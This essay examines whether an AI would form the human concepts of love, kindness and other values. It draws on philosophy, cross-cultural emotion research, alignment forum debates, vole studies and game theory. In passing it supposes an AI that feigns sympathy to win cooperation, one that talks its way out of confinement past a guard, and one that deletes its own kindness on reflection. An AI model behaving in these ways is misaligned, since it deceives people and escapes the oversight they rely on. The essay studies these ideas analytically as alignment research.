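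On the robust concern account, which Prinzing attributes to Harry Frankfurt, to love someone is to take on her interests as one's own. This is close to the feature that Hegi and Bergner's participants treated as necessary, and it easily handles the case of the silent colleague. It has more trouble with people who have plenty of concern but no love. An aid worker, for example, may spend thirty years feeding people in distant famines, entirely for their sakes, without loving any of them. Helm objects in *Personal Love and Intimacy* that the concern involved in love differs in kind from our concern for famine victims because it is part of love. If he is right, we can't explain love as a greater amount of the same concern.

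On the valuing account, to love someone is to value that person in a distinctive way. Some philosophers, including David Velleman, think the lover responds to a value the beloved already has, while others think the lover bestows it. Krishek (2022), in *The Focus of Love*, objects that the value in Velleman's account comes from being a person, a quality everybody has, so what is particular about the beloved drops into the background. All the children in a school play are equally persons, and a father in the audience may agree that his daughter is no more valuable than the rest, but he would not accept another child in exchange for her.

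The last account treats love as an emotion, like fear or anger. Each of these is properly about something, as fear is about danger. D. W. Hamlyn argued in 1989 that nothing plays this role for love. Wong (2025) also argues that most emotions are egocentric, while the love between family members, lovers and friends is a concern about another's well-being for their own sake. A dying woman might spend her last weeks making sure that her husband will have friends around him when she is gone. She won't be there to enjoy the result, and her love does not seem to come and go with what she feels from one hour to the next, including irritation with him.

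Concern for the other person's good matters in all four examples, though only one of the theories makes it the whole of love. This is some reason to treat concern as the core of the concept. But the aid worker example shows that an AI could have the concept of concern and still miss what distinguishes love from benevolence.

### Love across languages and societies

Almost all of this evidence comes from the English-speaking world. Dictionaries translate the English "love" as *sevgi* in Turkish and *szerelem* in Hungarian, but the three words don't necessarily mean the same thing. Hungarian also has *szeretet*, which means love for parents, children and friends.

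*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) compared emotion words in 2,474 languages from 20 families. The researchers looked for words that name two concepts, assuming that this often happens when people see the concepts as similar. Persian, for example, has a single word for grief and regret, and a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for grief and anxiety. For each language family, the researchers drew a network linking 24 emotion concepts by these shared words, then found the most tightly linked clusters. They measured how well the clusters in different families agreed, using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

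The average score was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colour concepts, which the researchers analysed in the same way. When they kept only the comparisons in which clusters were more alike than chance would predict, the scores rose to 0.22 and 0.41. Language families that were geographically close agreed somewhat more about emotions than distant ones did, which suggests that contact and common ancestry shaped the meanings.

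In nearly all the language families, though, the best predictor of which emotions clustered together was either valence (how pleasant an emotion is) or activation (how much it arouses the body). Valence was the more common of the two. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom shared a cluster. Love was one notable exception, because some Austronesian languages use the same word for love and pity. Jackson and colleagues infer that speakers of these languages may think of pity as more positive, or love as more negative, than other people do.

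But a shared word is only weak evidence of a shared concept. English speakers use "love" for both pizza and a spouse without confusing the two feelings, and an Austronesian speaker who uses one word for love and pity may likewise distinguish them. Grouping the two is not very exotic either, because compassionate love, like pity, begins with seeing that someone is in need. A language that does so may give more prominence to a kind of love that English speakers also recognise.

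The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues, more radically, that English "love" is itself a local category. If she is right, it is a mistake to look for the word for love in every language and then ask what else that word means. The study by Jackson and colleagues is open to this objection because its networks use the same concept labels for every language family. The comparison with colours shows that labelling alone is unlikely to explain why emotion concepts vary so much, but it cannot show that "love" was the right concept to compare across languages.

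Anthropologists once widely believed that romantic love was a Western invention. *Love and Structure* quotes Ralph Linton, who suggested in 1936 that people capable of love as Hollywood portrayed it were about as common as people who could have genuine epileptic fits. Jankowiak and Fischer tested this belief on the 166 societies with usable records in a standard sample of 186. They defined romantic love as an intense attraction, in an erotic context, where the lover idealises the other person and expects the attraction to last for some time.

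William Jankowiak and Edward Fischer counted romantic love as present in a society if the records contained at least one of five signs from the first two years of a relationship. The signs were personal anguish and longing, love songs or folklore about the motives for romance, elopement out of mutual affection, local people's own accounts of passionate love, and the ethnographer's statement that romantic love existed. An elopement with no recorded motive did not count. They found romantic love in 147 of the 166 societies (88.5 per cent). In 18 of the other 19, the ethnographers mentioned affairs but not the reasons for them. In the remaining society, the ethnographer distinguished love from lust and denied that love occurred.

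The test was lenient. A single folktale could be enough to count a society as having romantic love, and in two cases Jankowiak and Fischer overruled an ethnographer who had said there was none. The result is still strong evidence against Linton, because a few people in love are enough to show that a society's customs have not made love impossible. It does not show that all these societies have the same concept of love, or that love is equally common in each.

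It also tells us little about caring love, since concern for the other person's good is not part of the definition. For companionate love, Prinzing cites several studies which found that its features remain central to the concept of love across cultures. Jankowiak and Fischer also mention Nisa, a !Kung woman from a hunter-gatherer society in the Kalahari, who contrasted the warmth and security she had with a husband with the often fleeting excitement of a lover. She made much the same distinction between companionship and passion as the psychologists do.

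### Whether emotions are natural kinds

The evidence about languages bears on a dispute over whether emotions are natural kinds, groupings that exist whether or not anyone has a word for them, as gold does. Basic-emotion theorists, following Darwin, think a few are. They argue that evolution gave all humans primary emotions such as anger and sadness, and that languages have words for these because everyone has them. They allow for cultural variation but generally do not try to predict it, and they have disagreed about whether love is one of the primary emotions.

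Barrett and other constructionists deny that emotions such as anger have dedicated structures in the brain. They think the body supplies mainly pleasantness or unpleasantness and a degree of arousal, which people interpret with concepts learned from those around them. A pounding heart might be fear in one setting and infatuation in another. On this view, two societies with different emotion concepts may differ in what they feel as well as in how they describe it.

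Experiments have supported both sides. In an early study, people in a remote part of Papua New Guinea matched posed facial expressions to emotional situations about as well as North Americans did. More recent work in small societies has found much more variation. Jackson and colleagues note that studies with a training phase and fixed answer choices have tended to find universal emotions, while less constrained studies have found more differences.

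Jackson and colleagues' results fit constructionism well, since it predicts both the influence of geography and the importance of valence and activation. But a basic-emotion theorist can reply that the study measured words. People might all have the same feelings and still group them under different words, much as English and Omaha speakers group the same relatives differently. Jackson and colleagues concede that language may be an imprecise measure of experience.

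The dispute affects what it would mean for an AI to share the human concept of love. If love is a natural kind, people's concepts of it may differ while referring to the same thing, and an AI could correct its concept by studying that thing, as a chemist can correct a layman's concept of gold. If love is a construction, there may be no single human concept for the AI to match. It could match one community's concept or what all communities' concepts have in common, but if they have only valence and activation in common, that isn't enough to distinguish love from many other pleasant emotions.

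Caring love depends less on how this turns out, because it is defined by what a person is concerned about rather than by a feeling. But even people who share that concern may disagree about what it requires. Suppose a man is dying and has not been told, and his two daughters disagree about whether love requires them to tell him or to keep it from him. Both want what is good for him, for his own sake, so an AI that had learned only this much about love would have no basis for choosing which of them to help.

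## Concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them

The dying man's two daughters could know all the same facts about him and still disagree about which act is loving. Their disagreement may come from a difference between the daughters themselves, perhaps in how much each would mind being deceived. In a June 2024 comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky argued that many human concepts have boundaries that depend on the person drawing them, and that an AI is less likely to share these concepts than any others.

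### Electrons, actions and effort

Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to overlap most with ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, as "electron" does. He expects less overlap the more a concept depends on affordances, the things an agent can do with an object. "Chair" is partly such a concept, since a chair is something to sit on, and a system without a body never sits. He expects the least overlap for reflective concepts, which mix a representation of the world with facts about the mind doing the representing.

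Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Someone who calls a proof easy is describing both the proof and how hard people have to work at proofs. He argues that an AI might draw the line between easy and difficult somewhere else, or might not draw it at all, because easiness isn't in the environment and an AI may have no such thing as effort. It might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them, or simply into those it can predict and those it can't. He added that "easy to understand" is plausibly general enough for an AI to have a counterpart anyway. That qualification seems wise, because language models that reason at length before answering already use far more computation on some problems than on others, and a system with limited computation would have a reason to predict how much a problem will need.

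He counts human values as heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. He also thinks most people cannot tell when a concept is reflective, because they project its boundary onto the environment. For example, two paints can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same green to us, because the human eye has only three kinds of colour receptor. A machine with eight kinds of sensor might treat them as two colours. Most of us would say the paints are the same colour, without suspecting that this depends on our eyes.

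Yudkowsky's 2024 comment describes differences of degree and gives a reason for them, which is considerably different from *AGI Ruin*, where he described the AI's thoughts as alien throughout. We shouldn't make too much of the contrast, since he called *AGI Ruin* a rant and wrote the comment in conversation, a day after Wentworth's post appeared. But the later position avoids an obvious objection to the earlier one. As another commenter pointed out, an agent whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't learn about electrons from our books, because it wouldn't understand the books. It would have to rebuild science from scratch, and it would be bad at manipulating people. An AI that shared our concepts of physics but not our values would have neither problem.

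Yudkowsky also worried, separately, that current training methods may be unable to aim an AI at a target its builders choose, even if the AI has the right concept. He guessed that this explained more of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth replied that it didn't, because he doesn't expect such training to aim an AI reliably either. So the two disagree mainly about concepts.

### The argument step by step

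Yudkowsky did not lay his argument out in premises, but it seems to need four:

1. A learner forms the categories that serve its own predictions and actions.
2. The boundaries of some human categories depend on facts about human minds and bodies.
3. A learner with different internals has no use of its own for those boundaries.
4. People's values consist largely of such categories.

It follows that a learner with different internals will not form, for its own use, most of the categories that make up human values.

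Premise 1 fits the evidence from kinship terms, where many systems are workable and a community's circumstances help determine which one it uses. The example of colour is enough to establish premise 2. Critics mainly attack premise 3, whose truth depends largely on what "of its own" means.

One commenter wondered whether the argument proves too much, since human brains also differ. Two people must then associate somewhat different concepts with "be helpful", and by the same reasoning neither should be able to trust the other with much power. Another commenter answered that human brains share roughly the same architecture, whereas an AI might think of a task in terms of electricity or computing threads where a person thinks in terms of willpower. On this view, larger differences between people should appear only in unusual cases, such as someone whose genes prevent her from suffering. A third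 commenter added that an AI would also have different sensors and different means of acting.

So the difference is a matter of degree, and the argument does not establish how much difference is too much. The woman who cannot suffer is a useful test case. She feels no pain herself, but she can presumably learn that a child who touches a hot stove will scream and that the child's mother will come running. She could learn to use the word "painful" much as other people do. This does not settle whether she would have formed the concept in a world where nobody else felt pain.

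Premise 4 needs more support than it has received. A commenter defended it by observing that many of the things people want for their own sake are experiences, such as happiness or freedom from pain, and that people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only minimises the amount of blue in the universe need not consider itself unless it is blue. These examples show that human values are often *about* human minds, but not that the boundaries of human concepts depend on the mind that uses them. A vet's concept of pain in dogs, for example, is about dogs' minds, but its boundary doesn't depend on the vet's own mind. Supporting premise 4 requires concepts such as "insulting" or "a good death", which two people may apply differently even when they agree about what everyone involved is thinking and feeling.

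### Apples, gluons and marriages

A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* asked for examples of concepts that are and are not reflective in this sense. The answer listed "easy to understand", "appealing" and "native (according to me) representation" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective.

Nothing about physicists' minds affects what counts as a gluon, a particle that binds quarks together. People probably have the concept "apple" because they eat apples, and a creature that ate nothing might never form it. But a man who detests apples still agrees with everyone else about which fruits are apples, so human interests can explain why we have a concept without fixing its boundary. He will disagree with his neighbours about whether a bowl of apples is appealing, although none of them is mistaken about the fruit.

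Another commenter objected that "marriage" is reflective, because whether a couple counts as married depends on how much weight one gives to religion, law and tradition. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that two people were never married, while the commenter would say that they once were. Similarly, some people have held that two men can marry, and others that this is impossible.

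The priest and the commenter could settle much of their disagreement by saying which rules they have in mind. Both could accept that the couple were married under civil law and that the Church regards the marriage as void. Once they specify the rules, the answer no longer depends on their own minds. We can treat "appealing" similarly by specifying a person, since anybody can investigate what appeals to Anna. A commenter said that one can "unroll" all the reflective examples into facts about the speaker in this way.

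This makes the two lists look less different, but we still have to supply far more information about what appeals to Anna than about marriage law. A marriage code fits in a book that anyone can read, while a full account of what appeals to Anna would have to describe much of her mind. The dispute over whether two men could marry was also about more than which rules to choose. Many of those involved knew what the law said and thought it was wrong about marriage. They used the word to express a view of what marriage ought to be, and the commenter's objection is right about that use.

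Some notation helps in assessing premise 3. Let E(*x*, *m*) be how easily a mind *m* understands a thing *x*. When Anna calls a proof easy, she is describing E(proof, Anna), or perhaps E(proof, people like Anna), and she doesn't mention herself because *m* hardly ever changes. An AI that works with her could have uses for both E(proof, AI) and E(proof, Anna). Yudkowsky doubts that the AI has the concept "easy to understand" because it may have no use for E(proof, AI), but this doesn't bear on whether it has a use for E(proof, Anna).

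### Two uses of "love"

Suppose a neighbour says that Tom loves Ellen. Whether this is true depends on Tom's mind, for instance on whether he would still want her to be well if she left him. It doesn't depend on the neighbour's mind, so the concept is no more reflective in this use than the vet's concept of pain. Similarly, a commenter thought he could learn to predict what an imaginary species of intelligent aliens values and considers ethical without using his ability to reflect on himself. People usually judge one another by asking what they would think in the other person's place. An AI doesn't have to use this short cut, which might mislead it.

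The neighbour's own mind can still affect her verdict in two ways. First, she has to decide which inner states count as love, and people who study the concept disagree about whether passion without concern is enough. This is like choosing the rules for marriage, and we can deal with it by saying which kind of love we mean. Second, if "love" is a thick concept, her values may also affect her verdict, which would make "Tom loves Ellen" partly reflective.

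"This is the loving thing to do" depends much more on the speaker. One of the dying man's daughters, Ruth, would tell him that he is dying, and the other, Clare, would not. Part of what they need to know is what their father wants. If he once said that he would want to know, that may settle the matter, and an AI could discover it as well as a daughter could. But he may never have considered the question, or he may want the truth in the morning and comfort at night. Then any line the daughters draw between loving and unloving acts has to come at least partly from them.

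In the same notation, the verdict is a function of the act, the father and the speaker. When an AI predicts what Ruth will call loving, the third input is Ruth. An instruction to do the loving thing leaves that input unspecified. A human helper would fill it in with herself without noticing, and this usually works because her values are likely to be close to those of the person who asked. An AI could fill it in with Ruth, Clare, most people or itself, and Yudkowsky's worry applies most directly if it chooses itself. Even an AI that could predict every human verdict would still need to know whose verdict to follow.

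### People as part of the environment

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that people are part of the world that an AI has to predict. One commenter argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that human values depend on human internals, but so does anything that human behaviour strongly affects. An AI that represents such things efficiently should therefore include human values as somewhat explicit variables. People behave enough like agents with goals that an AI can predict what they will do with little computation by treating them as such agents.

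The invented bond with ten behaviours illustrates how much a variable for the bond simplifies prediction, whether or not the predictor can love anyone. To record the probability of every possible combination of ten behaviours, each of which either occurs or doesn't, a predictor needs 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, separate numbers. With a variable for the bond, it needs only 21: one for the probability of a bond, and two for each behaviour, with and without a bond. With twenty behaviours, the totals are 1,048,575 and 41. Adding a second variable for local custom, which affects only the five public behaviours, raises the total for ten behaviours from 21 to 32, still far below 1,023.

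The commenter suggested, less confidently, that an AI would also represent what people would come to value if they thought more about it. While watching a young cousin grow up, he had found it useful to have some idea of what the cousin would later care about. Someone objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they call their values. The commenter answered that professed values also help predict behaviour, because people use them to understand themselves and act partly on that understanding. Similarly, he said, knowing the correct answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict her students' mistakes. The objector agreed that a superintelligent AI would understand all this but doubted that anybody's values, professed or otherwise, would be coherent in circumstances very unlike our own.

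The maths comparison works best where there is an answer to find. The commenter allowed that there might be only a range of valid answers, and Ruth and Clare may be such a case. A good predictor could predict exactly how each would defend her choice after a month's thought, and they might still disagree.

The reply seems to refute premise 3 for any learner that has to predict people in detail. Such a learner needs the boundaries of human concepts, even though it would not use them to describe itself. Another reader similarly suggests that an AI with no concept of what people find easy to understand would be bad at talking its way out of confinement, since it might choose arguments too complicated for its guard to follow. An AI that is good at persuading people must have something that serves the same function as that concept. The reply is weaker for a system that studies only proteins or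 stars.

About a year and a half after Yudkowsky wrote, Wentworth accepted a version of the reply in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any mind that models people, though he wasn't confident. But he did not expect an AI to use it as people do. He concluded that people cannot rely on their intuitions about one another to predict what an AI will do with such a concept. They might still use the concept to align the AI, as long as they don't assume that an AI that has the concept will also care about it. He guessed that Yudkowsky would mostly agree.

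Wentworth also came to doubt that corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky had described it by asking an AI to imagine that it is prone to mistakes and is building another AI, and to consider how it would want that second AI to behave. This description involves a mind thinking about itself, but there may be a more direct description of the same behaviour that doesn't. The same could be true of some loving acts. "Do what your grandmother would have done" refers to the mind of a particular woman, but she might have sat with the sick man, held his hand and answered truthfully if he asked, and someone who never knew her could follow that description.

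### What a predictor of people might lack

Another commenter on Wentworth's post accepted that powerful AIs will understand humans well but still rejected the natural abstraction hypothesis. People's picture of the world produces some wrong predictions, and an AI will aim to make far fewer. If that requires very different concepts, the AI might use ours only to represent how we think. A historian of medicine can work out which remedy a seventeenth-century physician would have prescribed for an excess of yellow bile without using yellow bile to explain her own headaches. An AI might similarly understand "love" as a term in a theory it had no reason to accept.

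This possibility is hard to rule out, but love may differ from yellow bile. Physicians who blamed yellow bile were wrong about what made their patients ill, whereas Ellen may be right when she says that Tom loves her. Her belief may also predict his behaviour as well as anything short of a brain scan. Any better theory of Tom would have to account for the same behaviour, and it may well still include something close to love as a summary, much as physicists kept the concept of temperature after they learned about molecules.

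A different commenter doubted that there is a single correct account of human concepts for an AI to discover. We can equally well say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, that it wants only its own sensor to be at 20 degrees, or that it wants the whole world to be. When it breaks, we can say that it has changed its mind or that it would like someone to repair it. Its behaviour doesn't tell us which description is right, because it never had a goal that extended to such cases. The commenter suggested that a superintelligent AI would face the same problem in describing us.

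People behave in much more complex ways than thermostats, and they can answer questions, so the evidence about them rules out far more interpretations of what they want, but some ambiguity remains. Suppose a mother telephones her son every Sunday. She might want him to be happy, to know that he is happy, or to be the one who makes him happy. The same phone call serves all three wishes, and she may never have asked herself which she has. An AI that could make him happy without her, or convince her with false reports that he was happy, would force a choice between these wishes. A variable that predicted her phone calls perfectly might not be enough to determine which choice would be faithful to her love.

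The reply also leaves open whether a concept that an AI uses to predict people will play any part in what the AI wants. The commenter who proposed the reply saw little reason to expect that it would by default. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone compared an AI playing Abraham Lincoln to an actor who convincingly plays a serial killer without wanting to kill. The AI would use some rough model of human kindness to play Lincoln, but we could infer little from that about how it would behave when it stopped playing him.

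*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful. It argues that current AI systems need to understand concepts such as "honesty" very early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the systems want. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make our ancestors care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of doing so. Yudkowsky argues in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies* that even if we had a device that perfectly evaluated what we want an AI to value, the problem would still be too hard, because nobody has a way to direct an AI's values at any chosen thing.

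### Whether an outsider could find the pattern

Philosophers argued about a similar problem long before language models existed. John McDowell held that the cases that fall under a thick concept, such as cruelty, need not share any pattern visible to someone outside the evaluative outlook it belongs to. Pulling the wings off a fly, reading a shy boy's diary aloud and leaving a letter unanswered for a year might all be cruel, but they have almost nothing in common as movements, sounds or even injuries. Someone who sees why each is bad can recognise new examples, but on McDowell's view, someone who doesn't could memorise the list without knowing how to continue it.

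Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that a concept people can learn must have a pattern. A child hears the word "cruel" applied to a limited number of acts and then applies it correctly to new ones. If the acts had nothing in common, her success would be inexplicable. The pattern may be too complicated for anyone to write down.

One could accept this and still partly agree with McDowell. The child remembers examples, but she also winces when someone humiliates her friend, and she may group the acts largely by this response. The acts would then share an effect on creatures like her, which an outsider who looked only at the acts would miss. That outsider resembles the learner with different internals in Yudkowsky's argument. But the reply that people are part of the environment applies here too, because the outsider can study the child as well as the acts. Similarly, someone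 who sees no colours could still learn which paints match by studying the human eye.

A trained classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, could provide evidence in this dispute. Suppose researchers collect several thousand short descriptions of acts, ask people which acts are loving, train a classifier on most of the answers, and test it on the rest. If it does well, people's verdicts follow a pattern that a machine can learn from written descriptions, which would count against the view that the verdicts have no learnable pattern at all. The result would count against McDowell only if the program were really an outsider.

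If a program learned to apply an evaluative concept from described examples, its success probably would not settle whether competence requires a grasp of the evaluative outlook, as McDowell holds, or whether anybody could find the pattern without it. Saying that a man "gently" covered his wife with a blanket already partly evaluates what he did. The researchers could remove such words, but a program first trained on a vast body of human writing would already have met the evaluative outlook many times. A fairer test would use a learner that had never met human evaluations and give it only bare descriptions of what people did. Even then, failure wouldn't prove McDowell right, since the learner might have needed more examples.

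The score could also mislead. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 test descriptions, the person's manner matches the verdict: warm people do loving things and cold people don't. The other 100 include a brusque sister who drives all night to a hospital and a charming nephew who visits his aunt only when she is revising her will. A program that had learned to detect only warmth would score 90 per cent but get all 100 of these wrong. To tell whether it had learned more, researchers would need to test it on kinds of acts that were missing from its training and for which the obvious clues suggest the wrong verdict.

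The researchers would also have to decide what to do when people disagree. One option is to keep only the acts about which three randomly chosen people give the same verdict. If 95 per cent of people would call an act loving, three of them will agree 86 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent would, three will agree 28 per cent of the time. The filter therefore removes most of the cases where the verdict depends on who is judging, and a program could do very well on the rest without being tested on many disputes like Ruth and Clare's. If the researchers kept the disputed cases, an excellent program might report that 55 per cent of people would tell the dying man. Both daughters could accept that figure and still disagree about what to do.

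## Which emotional and social concepts a non-human learner would form by itself

A system that has never read human writing might still form something close to our concept of love if it had to predict people. A learner surrounded by non-human agents is a harder case, because it would form the concept only if the concept is useful in social life generally.

Most arguments about whether kindness is natural are about the motive to be kind. A swindler can understand kindness without being kind, so we may learn little about the concept from these arguments.

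### Understanding people without feeling for them

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky separates empathy from sympathy. Empathy, as he uses the word, is predicting what another person will do by putting our own brain into something like their state and seeing what it does. This works because our brains are similar, whereas brains are too complicated for anyone to predict by building a theory from scratch, as physicists did for gravity. Sympathy is smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt, so it affects what we want as well as what we expect.

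He tentatively suggests that sympathy began within families. A mother who winces when her baby winces will deal with cold, hunger and thorns without needing a separate urge for each. A more abstract desire for her relatives to get what they want would have the same effect, but it would require a representation of wanting, whereas the mechanism for mirroring others already existed. Sympathy could then have spread to allies. Vampire bats help one another by sharing blood, but someone who is glad whenever her friends are glad will help them in many more ways.

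An AI could instead run a separate model of a person, perhaps with quite different algorithms, and keep that model's states apart from its own. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only paperclips but still needs people's cooperation. It would smile when smiling was useful, and it would see people much as we see a machine that pays out coins if we pull its levers in the right order. He thinks we might trade and even cooperate with aliens like this, but could never be friends with them. He allows that a significant fraction of evolved species might have sympathy.

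This is a good argument that predicting people doesn't require sympathy, but the paperclip AI would still need many of our concepts to win people's cooperation. Where it has few observations, its versions of those concepts may be cruder than ours, since it can't fill the gaps by introspecting.

### Soares's case against natural kindness

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, wrote *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) against the hope that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, would tend to become kind in roughly the human way. He begins with evidence for that hope. Sociopaths have not taken over the human population, and people can often detect someone who wants to make a deal but doesn't care about them. He then gives four reasons for rejecting it:

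1. Other things can do the work that kindness did for our ancestors, which was presumably to make alliances easier. An agent could instead have a long record of honesty, let others inspect its reasoning, or merge with its allies outright.
2. Even an agent that adopts some of its partners' goals has many details to settle, such as how much of them to adopt, how long to stay patient and which kinds of cheating to notice. Our ancestors' environment and our kind of brain shaped the human answers. Different answers might produce something we wouldn't recognise as kindness.
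3. Empathy may depend on a quirk of human architecture. People plausibly model others with the machinery they use to model themselves, so another person's imagined pain is already in a form that can hurt. An AI may have no single thing that does what pain does in us.
4. Kindness may not survive reflection. An AI might notice that it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, and remove the inconsistency by dropping the niceness.

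Several readers accepted much of this but doubted that it matters for AI. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social motives, agreed that rerunning evolution would be a bad way to get kind machines, but he thought researchers could learn how human drives work and then adapt them. Another commenter argued that our ancestors' circumstances affect us only through the design of our minds, so an engineer could copy the relevant parts of the design and ignore the history. If empathy requires the same machinery for oneself and others, engineers can build that in.

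The same commenter thought that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would avoid resolving its inconsistencies in ways it could foresee would destroy that value. This seems right, but the agent could still lose the value before it comes to approve of it. Someone else objected to the word "unnatural" in Soares's title, because niceness occurs often in nature, and proposed "contingent" instead. "Contingent" is more accurate and is strong enough for Soares's argument, because a builder can't rely on an outcome that could easily have been different.

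His points about empathy and reflection concern only the motive to be kind, since an AI that deleted its own kindness might still know exactly what it had deleted. His point about details bears on the concept of kindness, because agents with different rules for patience and cheating would give a learner different behaviour to predict. His point about alternatives also bears on the concept, because agents that form alliances by inspecting one another's programs might show very little kindness for a learner to notice.

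Wentworth was agnostic about whether human values as a whole are a natural abstraction. He thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural, though he was not very confident, and he agreed that they might be natural only in a world populated mainly by human minds. As an analogy, another commenter said that most civilisations would have the concept of a sphere, but few would think of the exact shape of a human body until they met us, after which they would soon have a shorthand for it.

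### Attachment in voles

Biologists have some evidence about how easily attachment arises and how much it depends on particular mechanisms. Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting pairs. *But What Behavior?*, a 2026 article, recounts that researchers trapping wild voles tended to catch the same prairie voles together repeatedly, but usually caught nearby montane voles alone. In the laboratory, a bonded prairie vole huddles with its partner and is aggressive towards strangers of the opposite sex.

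Animals can form friendships without forming pair bonds. *Social selectivity and social motivation in voles* (Beery, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) compared prairie voles, which bond with both mates and peers, with meadow voles, which bond with peers but not mates. Females of both species worked harder to reach a familiar animal than an unfamiliar one.

Prairie voles can form pair bonds without a working oxytocin receptor, although researchers thought for decades that pair bonding depended on the hormone oxytocin. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, infusing oxytocin into females' brains made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and adding a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no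 working receptor, then housed each animal with a normal mate for seven days. Males and females from all three lines then huddled more with their partners than with strangers, much as normal voles do. Most also rejected strangers, although males from one line were not significantly more aggressive towards strangers than towards their partners. Mothers without the receptor nursed their young, though fewer pups survived and those that did weighed less.

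Berendzen and colleagues suggest that the earlier drugs may have acted on other receptors too, or that voles that never had the receptor develop a way to compensate. But the receptor still matters. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) note in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* that voles without it take longer to prefer their partners. They also found that females without the receptor investigated new males less than normal females did, while males without it investigated new females more than normal males did. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* reports that the same engineered voles were also slower to make friends with animals of their own sex, and that their friendships were less stable.

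These results count somewhat against the idea that attachment depends on one biological quirk, since voles can lose a component that many researchers thought essential and still bond. But the engineered voles kept the rest of a prairie vole's brain, so we can't infer that a machine with a very different design would also form bonds. Monogamy has also evolved many times among these voles, according to an article by Robert Sanders of UC Berkeley. That looks like convergence, although the species started from very similar brains. Montane voles manage without pair bonds, so evidently not every mammal needs attachment to a mate.

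The experiments studied voles' motives, and didn't test whether a vole can tell that two *other* voles are bonded, which would be better evidence that it has the concept. Huddling doesn't show caring love either, because a vole may want its partner close without caring about the partner's welfare.

### Innate drives and learned concepts

Byrnes's theory of where such motives come from, which he calls a sketch, appears in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). It divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random settings and learns during a person's life. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows logic that the genes specify. It contains our innate drives, which *Social drives 1* compares to the reward function in reinforcement learning, the rule that scores what an AI does. Pain counts as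 bad, eating when hungry counts as good, and there are dozens of other drives.

Some of the drives are social, and Byrnes thinks they underlie compassion, friendship, love and spite. In *Social drives 2*, he proposes that the brain has an innate setting for each person we know, which ranges from friend to enemy. In his example, two sisters' parents must choose one restaurant, and Alice wants pizza while Beth wants sushi. Beth's pleading makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth a little towards "enemy". If Beth moves far enough, her disappointment will please Alice instead of paining her.

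The main puzzle for the theory is how an innate drive can respond to a learned concept. Genes can specify a reaction to sugar on the tongue, but they can't specify which of Alice's brain cells will come to represent "my sister is disappointed". Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he argues that rodent studies clearly show that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and elsewhere in the Steering Subsystem can orchestrate innate social reactions. He concedes that this makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that all human social instincts work the same way.

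If Byrnes is right, the concept and the motive come from different parts of the brain. An AI with an equally good learning system but a different reward function might recognise Beth's disappointment as reliably as Alice does and not care about it. Byrnes considers this indifference the default, since people don't care about countless facts, such as whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves.

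But a learner's drives also affect what it pays attention to. A baby who enjoys faces will spend thousands of hours studying them. A system with no social rewards and no practical need to deal with others might ignore them and form only a crude idea of how they treat each other.

### What repeated dealings reward

Game theory provides an argument for convergence that doesn't depend on brains at all. Suppose two farmers can help with each other's harvest. Helping costs the helper 1 and is worth 3 to the other. If they will only ever share one harvest, each does better by staying at home, whatever the other does. Now suppose that after each harvest there is a probability *w* of another, and that one farmer plays Tit for Tat, which means helping the first time and then copying whatever her neighbour did last. A neighbour who always helps gains 2 per harvest, or 2/(1 − *w*) in total on average.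 A neighbour who never helps gains 3 once and nothing afterwards. Always helping is therefore better when

2/(1 − *w*) > 3, or *w* > 1/3

If *w* is 0.9, the totals are 20 and 3.

The calculation applies to any agents that meet repeatedly, remember one another and can gain from each other's help. Such agents have good reason to distinguish partners who return favours from those who don't, so reciprocity is a strong candidate for a natural concept. It isn't inevitable, because two farmers who both expect no help have no reason to start helping.

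Reciprocity gives people no reason to help a partner who can't repay them. If a farmer breaks her back and can never work again, her neighbour gains nothing by bringing in her harvest. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions such as love and guilt can benefit the people who feel them, because they commit those people to act against their narrow interests in such cases. Others will trust a person with this commitment enough to offer partnerships they wouldn't offer to someone who helps only out of self-interest.

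To see what this argument needs, suppose a woman would gain 2 by sharing her life with a man who would nurse her through a long illness, and lose 6 by sharing it with one who would leave. If *p* is the probability that he would stay, she should accept him only if

2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 3/4

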